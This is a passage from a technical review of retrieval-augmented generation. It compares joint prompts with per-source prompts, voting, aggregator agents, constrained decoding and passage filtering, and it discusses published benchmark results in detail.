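Here *s_k* is the token's logit in that stream, *s*₀ its logit without any passage, and *r_k* a relevance score between 0 and 1 from the search system. The constant *β* raises the scores of tokens that the passage makes more likely, and *γ* sets how much relevance affects the score. The program takes the token with the highest score in any stream and adds it to the text in every stream before choosing the next one.

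The table compares PCED with a joint prompt and with a prompt that holds only the top-ranked passage. An output counts as right if it contains the correct answer.

| Model and test | Top passage only | 90 passages, joint prompt | 90 passages, PCED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo, Natural Questions | 60 | 76 | 81 |
| Mistral-Nemo, HotpotQA | 54 | 64 | 66 |
| Mistral-Nemo, MuSiQue | 17 | 28 | 34 |
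| Mistral-Nemo, QAMPARI | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| Mistral-Nemo, QUEST | 38 | 19 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 58 | 79 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 49 | 66 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MuSiQue | 7 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QAMPARI | 72 | 86 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QUEST | 39 | 44 | 40 |

PCED scored higher than the joint prompt on Natural Questions and MuSiQue with both models, but lower on QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers. On QUEST, Mistral scored half as high with 90 passages in one prompt as with the top passage alone.

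But PCED also uses relevance scores, which the joint prompt lacks. Without them, it scored 57 on HotpotQA and 71 on Natural Questions with Mistral, and 46 and 52 with Llama, all below the joint prompt's scores. So on these two tests, separating the passages made answers worse, and the relevance scores made up for it. A joint prompt could use the same scores by leaving out the least relevant passages, but Corallo and Papotti tested joint prompts only with 1 passage and with 90.

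PCED's speed advantage is less doubtful. It produced its first token in as little as 0.14 seconds, compared with 25.5 seconds for the joint prompt.

### Reading groups of pages in turn

Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, divided the search results into groups and stopped at the first group that produced an answer. A BM25 search ranked whole Wikipedia pages, and the program gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one group of pages at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The prompt asked for up to 200 words of reasoning, the page that supported the answer, and the answer itself. If the pages didn't contain the answer, the model was to explain why and write "Answer not found in the given context". The program moved on to the next group only after this reply.

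The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one. For reading in turn, the average number of pages read is in parentheses.

| Pages in the prompt | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, joint prompt | 55.9 | 82.9 | 50.2 |
| 100, joint prompt | 57.2 | 83.9 | 51.8 |
| 200, joint prompt | 56.9 | 83.1 | 51.1 |
| Groups, read in turn | 57.8 (76.8) | 83.9 (65.2) | 52.0 (70.4) |

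Reading in turn scored within 0.6 points of the best joint prompt. Lengthening the joint prompt from 100 whole pages to 200 lowered its score by less than a point.

Reading in turn used 23% to 35% fewer pages than the 100-page prompt. Wang, Ma and Kumar give the token savings as "over 50%" in one place and as a factor of about 1.5 in another. The page counts fit "over 50%" only in comparison with the 200-page prompt, and they roughly fit the factor of 1.5 in comparison with the 100-page prompt.

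The experiment is only a weak test of separate prompts. Groups of 60 pages worked best on Natural Questions. If the main results used that size, an average of 65 to 77 pages per question means that the first group settled most questions, and for those the method was the same as a joint prompt with 60 pages.

In a further test, Wang, Ma and Kumar reversed the order, so that the model processed an average of 3.8 groups without the answer before reaching a useful one, compared with fewer than 0.5 in the normal order. Accuracy fell considerably. When they tested the model directly on groups without a relevant page, it gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would avoid a false answer on three such groups in a row only about 10% of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt did not help significantly.

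Stopping at the first answer makes one such error final. A vote could correct it using the other prompts' answers, but only if the false answers didn't agree with one another. Small per-source prompts would produce such errors more often than groups of 60 pages, because more of them would lack the answer.

### Repeated votes on the same evidence

*Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (Xie and Sun, 2026) describes VOTE-RAG, which votes over repeated runs of a joint prompt, although its name may suggest per-source voting. Three model calls each write a search query, and the program pools the results. Three more calls each answer from the entire pool, and the program returns the most common answer.

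Xie and Sun compared it with ordinary RAG, which uses one query and one answer, on 500 questions from each test. They used Llama-3.1-8B and measured the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

| Test | Ordinary RAG | VOTE-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| PopQA | 37.6 | 38.9 |
| StrategyQA | 62.6 | 61.6 |
| HotpotQA | 25.8 | 29.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 14.8 | 28.6 |

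On the first four tests, the difference is at most 1.3 points, or about six questions. The large gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA probably comes from better searching. Ordinary RAG retrieved three paragraphs, while VOTE-RAG's three queries could bring in up to nine. IRCoT, which improves the searches but doesn't use voting, reached 22.8 on the same test. Xie and Sun didn't test generating just one answer from all the retrieved text combined, which would have isolated the effect of voting.

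The scores of 61.1 and 38.9 also can't come from a single run on 500 questions, since each question is worth 0.2 points. They may be averages over several runs, but the other methods' scores show no sign of averaging.

*Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2024) offers a cleaner comparison of a single and a repeated joint prompt because the text stayed the same. Eight models each answered every prompt eight times on seven tests, with texts averaging between 3,600 and 18,400 words. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in only 3 of the 56 combinations of model and test. On the question-answering tests, it made eight combinations significantly worse.

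Two of the three improvements were on MuSiQue, where GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 33.3 to 36.1 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 20.9 to 25.5. Llama's score fell from 47.1 to 32.0 on Qasper, a test about scientific papers.

Byerly and Khashabi took a majority vote only on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test, where no model improved significantly. For free-text answers, which make up most of these results, they had GPT-4o choose the best of the eight samples. The single answer used the most probable token at each step, while the eight samples used a temperature of 1.0, so any harm from that randomness lowers the scores for repeated sampling.

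Byerly and Khashabi attribute the poor results of voting over repeated samples to position bias, since a model that overlooks a document in one sample tends to overlook it in the others. In one test, models had to identify which of 30 documents contained the answer. When that document was at the end, all eight samples were wrong in nearly 60% of cases, so voting could not have produced the right answer in those cases. Newer models show much weaker position effects, so this kind of voting may work better with them.

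Voting over repeated samples helped much more with the short arithmetic problems used by Shi, Chen and colleagues. Sampling a joint prompt several times and voting is therefore a serious alternative to separate prompts when the prompt is short and the errors vary, as in many systems with three sources. It is a weaker alternative when the prompt runs to thousands of words and every sample misses the same passage.

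### Facts from several sources

Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. One source names the director and another gives her birthplace, so no per-source prompt contains both facts. Researchers call this a multi-hop question.

*Read the Route* (2026) offers an explanation based on the model's attention heads. Some heads pick out the linking name, here the director's, when the model processes the question and the passages together. The test used links in MuSiQue questions whose supporting passage was not among the top five search results. The heads ranked the right name first 55.3% of the time, compared with at most 34.2% for methods that compare vectors. When the question and each passage were encoded separately, the heads kept only 29% of their advantage over chance. A per-source prompt separates less of the text, since it includes the question with each passage, but it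 still separates the passages from one another.

How well separate prompts work depends on what information they can pass on. Corallo and Papotti tested a method in which the model summarizes each passage separately and then answers from all the summaries. With Mistral, this method scored 56 on HotpotQA and 26 on MuSiQue, compared with 64 and 28 for the joint prompt. Because the model summarizes each passage without seeing the others, it may omit a fact needed to connect them.

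PCED did better on both tests with the same model because its streams share the answer as they write it. In one HotpotQA example, the output took the linking name from one passage and then the final answer from another. This requires an answer long enough to mention the linking name, which a yes-or-no answer about two columns is not.

On QAMPARI, where each question has many separate answers, the method that summarizes each passage scored 85 with Mistral, compared with 74 for the joint prompt. Each passage can contribute its own item to the list, and the final call only has to collect them. A majority vote would discard the items that only one passage supports.

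### A discussion instead of a vote

Sources can also disagree because a question has more than one right answer. If the question is when Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963 for the basketball player and another 1956 for the professor. A good answer gives both years, but a vote returns only one.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, designed MADAM-RAG for such cases. A separate model call, or agent, answers from each document. Another call, the aggregator, combines the answers into one and adds an explanation. The agents then receive this explanation and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

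The comparison used three tests. FaithEval questions have one right answer but come with conflicting documents, AmbigDocs questions have several right answers, and RAMDocs combines both problems and adds irrelevant documents. An output counts as right only if it includes every correct answer and no wrong one.

| Model and design | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, joint prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
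| Llama-3.3-70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, joint prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, joint prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG scored higher than the joint prompt in all nine comparisons. On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini did worse with the joint prompt than without any documents, when it scored 31.0. These are some of the best results for reading documents separately.

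However, the per-source method used far more calls. RAMDocs averages 5.5 documents per question, so three rounds with an aggregator take about 20 calls, compared with one for the joint prompt. Wang, Prasad and colleagues didn't have the model review its answer to the joint prompt or attempt it several times.

Most of the gain came from the first round, not from the discussion that followed. With Llama on FaithEval, the later rounds added 5.3 points, so a single round would already have scored 37.8, or 10.5 points more than the joint prompt. The aggregator mattered more than the discussion. Without it, the program listed the agents' answers, and accuracy was 19 points lower, partly because a list with one wrong answer counts as wrong. A majority vote might have removed some of those errors, but nobody tested one.

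The agents did not do well with many false documents either. In a test with two correct documents and up to three that promoted a false answer, every method became less accurate as false documents were added, although MADAM-RAG remained the most accurate.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) shows more directly when an aggregator should replace a vote. It compares the answers of a model that reads four candidate solutions to a problem with a vote over the same four. When exactly one candidate was right, the model was right 67.2% of the time and the vote 15.6%. When at least two were right, the vote scored 96.0% and the model 88.7%, but they differed on only 14 problems, too few to be sure which is better. When all four were wrong, the model's accuracy was 15.5%, compared with 27.7% when it solved the problem without reading them.

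An aggregator therefore looks much better than a vote when only one source has the answer. The advantage may be smaller for retrieved facts, because a model can check the steps of a solution but often can't check which date is right when two sources disagree.

### A vote pulled toward its weaker prompts

A majority vote over several prompts can also be less accurate than the best prompt alone. In *To Ensemble or Not*, Trad and Chehab (2024) asked models to classify 1,000 web addresses, half phishing and half legitimate. GPT-3.5 was right 85.4% of the time with no worked examples in the prompt, 87.9% with one and 85.6% with two. A majority vote over the three prompts did slightly worse than the one-example prompt, which Trad and Chehab attribute to the two weaker prompts outvoting the best one.

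Weaker prompts are only part of the explanation. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have reached about 95%, so the prompts must mostly have failed on the same addresses.

For the other four models, whose prompts were closer in accuracy, the vote matched or beat the best prompt. Voting across models gave similar results. A vote over all five models never beat GPT-4 alone, but a vote over three models of similar quality beat each of the three.

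The prompts contained no retrieved text, so the study did not test the effect of separating evidence. It still shows why the comparison should include the single-source cell. Sources probably differ in usefulness more than these prompts did, and in KCMF's largest test, too, the best single source slightly outperformed the vote. Trad and Chehab recommend testing the individual prompts and the vote on a sample of the data before choosing.

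### Tasks that have favored each design

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to predict which tasks still work when the text is split across several prompts. It multiplies three fractions: the share of the ideal score still possible after the split, the share of that left after errors on the individual parts, and the share of that left after the results are merged. If these are 90%, 80% and 95%, the system keeps about 68% of the ideal score. A single prompt avoids the losses from splitting and merging, but the model makes more errors as the text grows.

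The tests of splitting used texts of 128,000 tokens, with a final model call to merge the results. Splitting helped with finding a number in a long list, answering questions and summarizing. It made little difference for looking up a value by its key. It did worse at guessing which character in a long script had been masked, because the clues were spread throughout the dialogue.

The instructions for each part also had to change. To find the second-smallest number in the whole list, each call had to return the two smallest numbers in its part, because either could be the overall second-smallest. Voting on each part's second-smallest number would usually give the wrong answer.

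The best part sizes for question answering and summarization ranged from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The text from a few sources would usually fit into one part of that size, so these results don't support splitting a short joint prompt.

Splitting doesn't always help, even with very long texts. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) split long documents, which the models read as page images, into parts of at most 100 pages and merged the answers. Accuracy barely changed and stayed far below the 0.444 the models reached on documents under 100 pages. The merging step couldn't recover evidence missing from all the partial answers.

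The next table sorts the results by task. Wherever separate prompts did better, the joint prompt had only one model call. In all of those cases, the program combined the separate results using relevance scores or another model call, not a plain majority vote.

| Task | Better design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One fact among many similar passages | Separate, with relevance scores | PCED leads by 5 to 6 points on Natural Questions |
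| Conflicting documents or several right answers | Separate, with an aggregator | MADAM-RAG leads by 2 to 19 points |
| Questions and summaries on texts of 128,000 tokens | Separate, with a merging call | Xu, Zhu and colleagues |
| Ordinary factual questions | About equal | REPLUG and reading in turn are within a point of the joint prompt |
| Linked facts in different passages | Joint, unless the separate streams share their output | The joint prompt beats separate summaries by 2 to 8 points with Mistral |
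| Clues spread through a whole text | Joint | Masked characters in a script |

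## Malformed and unstable outputs

Xu and colleagues recommended separate prompts partly because their joint prompt produced more malformed outputs. People can easily confuse malformed outputs with unstable answers, which may change when the same prompt runs twice or when the passages are reordered. These three problems have different causes, and a developer can often fix them more cheaply than by voting across sources.

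### Measuring the three failures

A program can measure malformed output by trying to parse every output and counting the failures. Many systems ask for JSON, a text format for structured data, and check it against a schema, which lists the required fields and their permitted values. The count depends on how strict the check is. *LLMStructBench* (2026) separately counts outputs that contain valid JSON surrounded by other text, because a program can still extract the JSON.

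Researchers can measure run-to-run variation by sending the same prompt several times and counting how often pairs of runs agree. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, two runs agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A temperature of 0 removes most of this variation, but *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reject the setting.

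Researchers can measure sensitivity to order by shuffling the passages between runs. Some answers would change even without shuffling, so the test also needs reruns of the same prompt for comparison. If answers differ on 10% of the questions when the prompt is identical and on 15% when the passages are shuffled, order accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

None of these tests measures accuracy. A program that returned a valid "no" every time would get a perfect score on all three.

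### Format errors in very long prompts

The clearest results on length come from prompts much longer than a few retrieved passages. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) put a whole novel in each prompt, asked about the plot and told the model to mark its final answer in a fixed way. Each model received only the novels that fit its context window, and even the shortest novel had about 69,000 tokens.

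| Model | Malformed outputs, without reasoning | Malformed outputs, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | not run | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.7% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.1% | not run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Length alone doesn't explain these rates. GPT-4.1 and Gemini had the largest context windows and therefore received the longest novels, but they made few format errors.

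Format errors can also look like poor comprehension. On the novels that fit, o1 answered 51.7% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning answered 74.3%. If these scores count every malformed output as wrong, both models were right in about 75% of their well-formed answers.

The prompt put the format instruction before the novel and only the question after it. Repeating the instruction at the end would add almost no length, and Du, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt might help. In *KohakuRAG*, Yeh, Ku and colleagues (2026) made a similar change to a RAG system that returns JSON. Moving the question and instructions from before the retrieved text to after it raised the system's score from 0.418 to 0.752 with the fewest search results and from 0.704 to 0.811 with the most. That score combines answers, citations and abstentions, so it doesn't measure formatting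 separately, and the test had only 41 questions.

Agents that use tools also become less reliable as they have more to read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) increased the data relevant to each task from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 96.0% to 34.0%, and that of GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 38.7%. The agents often forgot earlier instructions, but they also explored too little and reasoned less well, so the drop was not due only to format errors.

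Long prompts may also cause a separate problem by containing more instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested models on writing short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. If it had followed each rule independently and as reliably as it did with 10 rules, it would have met all 40 rules 77% of the time (0.938⁴). Extra rules therefore made it less reliable on individual rules. Separate prompts don't help, because each one repeats all the rules.

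A second experiment by Eliav found more refusals in longer prompts, which a voting program would treat as abstentions. When a question contained a false claim, Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined to answer if the prompt had about 2,000 tokens of text, but it declined 14.2% of the time at 16,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash declined less than 5% of the time at all of these lengths.

### Format errors with a few passages

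Recent models rarely break the format when the text is short. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, with a JSON schema in each prompt. Nineteen returned invalid JSON less than 2% of the time. These prompts resemble a small joint prompt, since many questions require facts from more than one passage.

Results for meeting transcripts, which are longer, were mixed. The share of GPT-5.4's outputs that fit the schema fell from 99.9% for Wikipedia text to 86.9% for transcripts, while Qwen3-30B's rose from 98.8% to 99.1%. The transcripts also had more complex schemas, so length may not be the reason for GPT-5.4's decline.

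Demanding schemas can cause frequent failures even in short prompts. Verma described schemas with length limits and naming rules to nine models but did not enforce the schemas during generation. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

There is little evidence on retrieved sources in particular. KCMF's all-in-one test combined several sources, but the two designs didn't use the same number of calls. A convincing test would use the same number of calls for both designs, vary the number of sources and count the malformed outputs.

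### Voting and retrying

Suppose 10% of outputs are malformed and the failures are independent. In a three-prompt vote, all three outputs would then be malformed 0.1% of the time (0.1³), and at least two would be usable 97.2% of the time. If exactly two are usable, the vote can still tie, with one "yes" and one "no".

Retrying the joint prompt gives the same protection with fewer calls. A program that retries only after a malformed output, up to three attempts in all, also fails 0.1% of the time. It makes 1.11 calls on average (1 + 0.1 + 0.01), while voting always takes three.

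Both calculations assume that the outputs fail independently. If the three outputs succeed or fail together half the time and independently otherwise, all three fail 5.05% of the time, about 50 times as often as with full independence.

Prompts that share a template are likely to fail together. In Verma's tests, all 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts failed for the same reason, because the model wrapped its JSON in Markdown code fences. Three per-source prompts with those instructions would probably have produced three malformed outputs. Retrying worked much better because the program added the error message to the prompt. The second attempt succeeded in 240 cases, and 451 of the 475 eventually succeeded.

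Deleting the extra marks would have taken even less compute, but across all the models, only 48.0% of the wrapped outputs were valid once Verma removed the marks. Most of the others also contained a field that was too long. The original error message didn't include the length error, so the model received that feedback only on a later attempt.

Other failures come from long outputs. *templar* (2026), a system that creates templates for radiology reports, could not parse 115 of 409 outputs from local models, mostly because the text broke off early. One-word answers should rarely have this problem.

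### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. It works as follows:

1. The program converts the required format into a set of states, each with a list of tokens that may come next.
2. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one.
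4. The program selects one of the permitted tokens, moves to the next state and repeats the process.

If *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a token *y* in that set is

$$p'(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\sum_{z \in A} p(z)}$$

Suppose a model would begin its answer with "The" 60% of the time, "yes" 25% and "no" 15%. If the format permits only "yes" and "no", their probabilities become 62.5% and 37.5%. The output would be valid, but the model would have to answer at a point where it would usually have started an explanation. It also couldn't abstain unless the format included an option such as "unclear". Without that option in a per-source vote, the model would have to vote even when the source contains no evidence.

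*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes two tools that work this way, Outlines and XGrammar. Model providers offer similar features as a request setting. A basic JSON mode requires only valid JSON, while a schema mode also requires particular fields and value types.

Structured-output modes work very well for simple formats. In *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025), nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta produced 1,620 outputs in these modes, and every output parsed.

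Complex schemas are harder. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested OpenAI's and Google's features and four open-source tools on about 10,000 schemas from real applications, and found gaps in what they support. Verma also points out that some rules can't be expressed in any JSON schema, such as a requirement that two fields agree.

A schema setting can coincide with more failures. In a small test on 115 meeting transcripts, Singh and colleagues found that it lowered GPT-5.4's share of valid outputs from 86.9% to 80.8%, though it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 86.0% to 95.6%. The limit of 2,048 output tokens may have cut off some answers, which a schema can't prevent.

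### Do format limits harm reasoning?

Singh and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found harm from constraining a model's output. Tam and colleagues reported that requiring formats such as JSON made models reason less well. Park and colleagues showed that simple constrained decoding distorts a model's probabilities and can favor worse outputs that fit the required format.

In the transcript test, however, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by only −0.7 to +3.3 points. The results don't necessarily conflict, because finding a fact in a transcript requires less reasoning than solving a problem. The risk is probably greatest when the format requires the answer first, as in the "yes" or "no" example. Letting the model reason before the constrained part of its output should avoid much of the harm.

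An output can fit the required format and still contain wrong values. On the Wikipedia questions, nearly all of GPT-5.4's outputs fit the schema, but only 48.6% had every value right. The true error rate is lower than this suggests, because the strict scoring counted "United States" as wrong if the expected answer was "American". *General Decision Models* (2026) found that accuracy fell as the input grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, even for a model that could choose only from a fixed set of outputs.

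### Different answers to the same prompt

Yeh and colleagues ran a joint prompt several times and took a majority vote. The score rose from 0.799 with one run to 0.886 with five and 0.895 with fifteen, so most of the gain came from the first five runs. They left blank answers out of the vote unless every run was blank. Counting blanks as votes lowered the five-run score to 0.866.

This gain is much larger than in most earlier tests of repeated joint prompts. One possible reason is that many answers were numbers that had to be accurate to within 0.1%, so small random mistakes mattered. The system could also search for more text when a run abstained, so the runs didn't always have the same evidence.

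Voting can't correct a mistake that keeps recurring. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) identified the most common wrong answer in eight runs and measured how often it appeared in eight more. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, that answer made up 42.8% of the new answers when the input stayed the same and 35.0% when the input was reordered. On a task with lists of 16 words, the figures were 14.7% and 6.9%. Reordering the input therefore makes repeated runs more useful, but many mistakes still recur.

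### Different answers after shuffling

*Stable-RAG* (2026) tested a model on all 120 orders of the top five search results. For one question from Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B's answer changed with the order. Its internal representations overlapped in the early layers but formed a separate cluster for each answer in the later layers. By then, the passage order had apparently steered the model toward a particular answer.

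Dsouza, Glaze and colleagues at the company Snorkel AI proposed a remedy called medoid voting in *Evaluating Language Model Context Windows* (2024). The program shuffles the documents, asks the question again and repeats this several times. It then converts each answer into a vector *e* and returns the answer that is most similar to all the others:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

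The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Suppose answers A and B have a similarity of 0.95, A and C 0.40, and B and C 0.30. Counting each answer's similarity to itself, the totals are 2.35 for A, 2.25 for B and 1.70 for C, so the program returns A. Unlike a majority vote, this method works when the answers use different words. But sentences that differ only in a date or a name may have very similar vectors, so the method may not separate right answers from wrong ones when such details matter.

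Medoid voting raised accuracy by 17.3 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 24.2 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and as few as three runs helped. It also beat repeated runs in a fixed order, so repetition alone does not explain the gain.

These figures probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use. In the fixed-order runs, Dsouza and colleagues always put the document with the answer a quarter of the way into the prompt, where the models did poorly, while shuffling could move it somewhere better. The documents also filled the context window. Newer models depend much less on position, and shuffling is likely to help less when the prompt contains only a few short passages. If the document is already in a good place, shuffling can make the answer worse. Removing "no information found" answers before the vote reduced this loss, but that is safe only if the documents contain the answer.

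Shuffling also leaves every passage in the prompt, including the misleading ones. *Judged in Company* (2026) studied a similar problem in prompts that ask a model to judge several items at once. Voting over different orders averages out the effect of order but not the effect of which items share the prompt. On two tasks, judging harm and grading answers, 11% to 20% of items received a different verdict in a random group than on their own. Judging items alone wasn't clearly more reliable, though. Those verdicts differed from the majority verdict of 13 groups 10.4% of the time, about as often as the verdict from one additional group did (11.0%).

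### Which failures a vote across sources addresses

Voting across sources most directly addresses the effect of source order, because no source comes before another. But if a source supplies several passages, their order can still affect its vote. With a joint prompt, a developer can avoid random changes in order without extra calls by always listing the sources in the same order, although that order may not be the best. With three sources, the developer can also run the joint prompt three times, rotating the sources so that each appears once in every position. This takes as many calls as a per-source vote and keeps all the evidence together.

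Run-to-run variation is harder to correct with a per-source vote, because when the model's answers for two sources differ, the cause could be either different evidence or a random mistake. Repeating the joint prompt and voting on the answers targets the random mistakes, and the developer can stop after a few runs if the answers agree.

Malformed output is the cheapest problem to fix. A developer can enforce the schema during generation, include an option to abstain, and retry any call whose output still fails, adding the error message to the prompt. Most questions will then need only one call, so preventing malformed output is a poor reason to pay for three calls for every question.

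## Other remedies and what working systems use

Majority voting is meant to outvote errors after the model has read the retrieved text. A developer can also change what the model reads, either by removing unhelpful passages or by having other model calls read the sources and return their findings. Neither approach requires changing the model that answers, as training on hard distractors does, and both can combine facts from different sources in the final prompt.

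### Removing harmful passages

*Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Oh and Thorne, 2023) reports a 10% improvement in accuracy on two question sets from filtering out passages that made answers worse, using existing search methods and no further training. The paper also explains that such passages are hard to identify because a model can answer wrongly even when it has the right passage, so a wrong answer doesn't show which passage caused it. Scoring by exact wording can also reject a correct answer.

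In *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue that search systems should now focus on removing noise, starting when they build the index. For example, an index can record when each document is valid. A program could then exclude a document giving the 2016 minimum wage when the question is about 2015. Closely related but wrong information of this kind misled models in the MisleadQA experiments.

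To support this argument, they gave Llama 2 different mixtures of gold and unhelpful passages for 500 questions from Natural Questions.

| Passages in the prompt | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| Only unhelpful passages | 8.0% |
| 1 gold, 9 unhelpful | 22.2% to 26.6%, depending on position |
| 3 gold, 7 unhelpful | 41.8% |
| 3 gold, 2 unhelpful | 51.4% |
| 5 gold | 61.0% |

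Given only one gold passage, the model scored 43.2% in one test and 47.0% in another, so perfect filtering would have nearly doubled its score in the third row. The second row shows that a prompt whose source has nothing useful can do worse than no retrieval, which is a risk for per-source voting. However, the model is old, and Mazuryk and colleagues showed that Llama 2's results depend strongly on the instructions.

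### Choosing how many passages to keep

A real filter has to choose passages without knowing the answer. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first decide how many passages to use and then which ones. A small classifier predicts from the question whether it needs two, three or four passages. A Mistral model with 12 billion parameters picks that many from the five that the search returns. Flan-T5-XL then answers from the chosen passages in a joint prompt.

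The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers with the best search method. All three tests include questions that require facts from several passages.

| Passages given to the answering model | MuSiQue | MultihopRAG | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 17.7 | 60.1 | 48.8 |
| Predicted number, in search order | 16.2 | 61.9 | 48.6 |
| Predicted number, chosen by Mistral | 19.9 | 62.5 | 52.9 |
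| The same, with the most relevant last | 20.2 | 62.5 | 53.1 |

Keeping fewer passages without reordering them helped only on MultihopRAG. On MuSiQue, even keeping the correct number of passages didn't help, and with another search method it lowered the score from 14.1 to 12.8 because the necessary passages were often further down the list. Letting Mistral choose both the number of passages and which ones to keep gave a score of 17.1, slightly below the score from simply using the top five.

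To measure the harm from distractors alone, Iratni and colleagues also simulated a perfect search on MuSiQue. The model scored 56.4 with exactly the necessary passages and 48.1 when distractors filled the prompt up to five passages. Using the classifier's predictions gave 53.5, only 1.2 points more than always using four passages, so always using four achieved most of the gain over five without a classifier.

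The gains in the table may also come from adding a stronger model, because the selection step uses Mistral, which is about four times as large as Flan-T5-XL. Iratni and colleagues didn't test how well Mistral would have answered the questions itself.

### Using attention to select documents

Luo, Cao and Luo (2025), in *AttnComp*, select documents by how much attention the question gives them. Their selector consists of the first 13 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and one additional attention layer. It reads an instruction, all the documents and the question. The score of a document *d* is the attention it receives, averaged over the tokens of the question *Q*:

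$$s_d = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \in d} a_{ij}$$

Here *a_ij* is the attention from question token *i* to document token *j*. The instruction gets a score in the same way, and all the scores sum to one. The program starts with the instruction's score and adds documents in descending order of score until the total reaches 0.95 or the next document scores below 0.01.

Suppose the instruction scores 0.05 and the top two documents score 0.55 and 0.37. The total is 0.97, so the program keeps two documents. If the instruction alone scores 0.96, the program keeps none. Luo and colleagues trained the additional layer on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA. For 2,000 of these, none of the 100 documents was relevant, and they trained the layer to direct attention to the instruction instead.

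The table gives accuracy when Llama-3.1-8B answers from 100 retrieved documents of about 100 words each, or from a selection of them.

| Documents in the prompt | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 42.7 | 34.7 | 15.5 | 53.9 | 64.7 | 42.3 |
| Top 10 | 40.0 | 31.8 | 15.5 | 55.5 | 64.4 | 41.4 |
| Top 5 | 37.9 | 30.4 | 13.9 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 39.6 |
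| AttnComp | 45.2 | 38.1 | 19.6 | 53.0 | 65.1 | 44.2 |

AttnComp shortened the text by a factor of 17 and raised average accuracy by 1.9 points. The gain came from the three tests with linked facts. On Natural Questions, keeping the top 10 documents worked best. Average F1 barely changed, at 38.4 compared with 38.3 for all the documents, so the improvement depends on the measure. Four other compression methods lowered average accuracy by about 3 to 6 points.

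The selector also cut the total time per question from 2.18 to 1.07 seconds, 0.91 of which went to running the selector. By contrast, CompAct, a compression method that summarizes the documents through repeated model calls, took 41.3 seconds.

The instruction's score could also be useful in a vote. Luo and colleagues subtract it from one to estimate confidence. On HotpotQA, answers with estimated confidence below 0.1 had an average F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.91 for those above 0.9. A per-source system could use such a score to leave out sources with nothing relevant, instead of relying on the model to abstain, but Luo and colleagues didn't test this.

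### Delegating the reading to sub-agents

When there is too much text for one prompt, a coordinating model can divide up the reading. In the research system that Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent plans the work and starts several sub-agents. Each one searches in its own context window and reports its findings to the lead agent, which combines them. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's posts, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens but typically returns 1,000 to 2,000.

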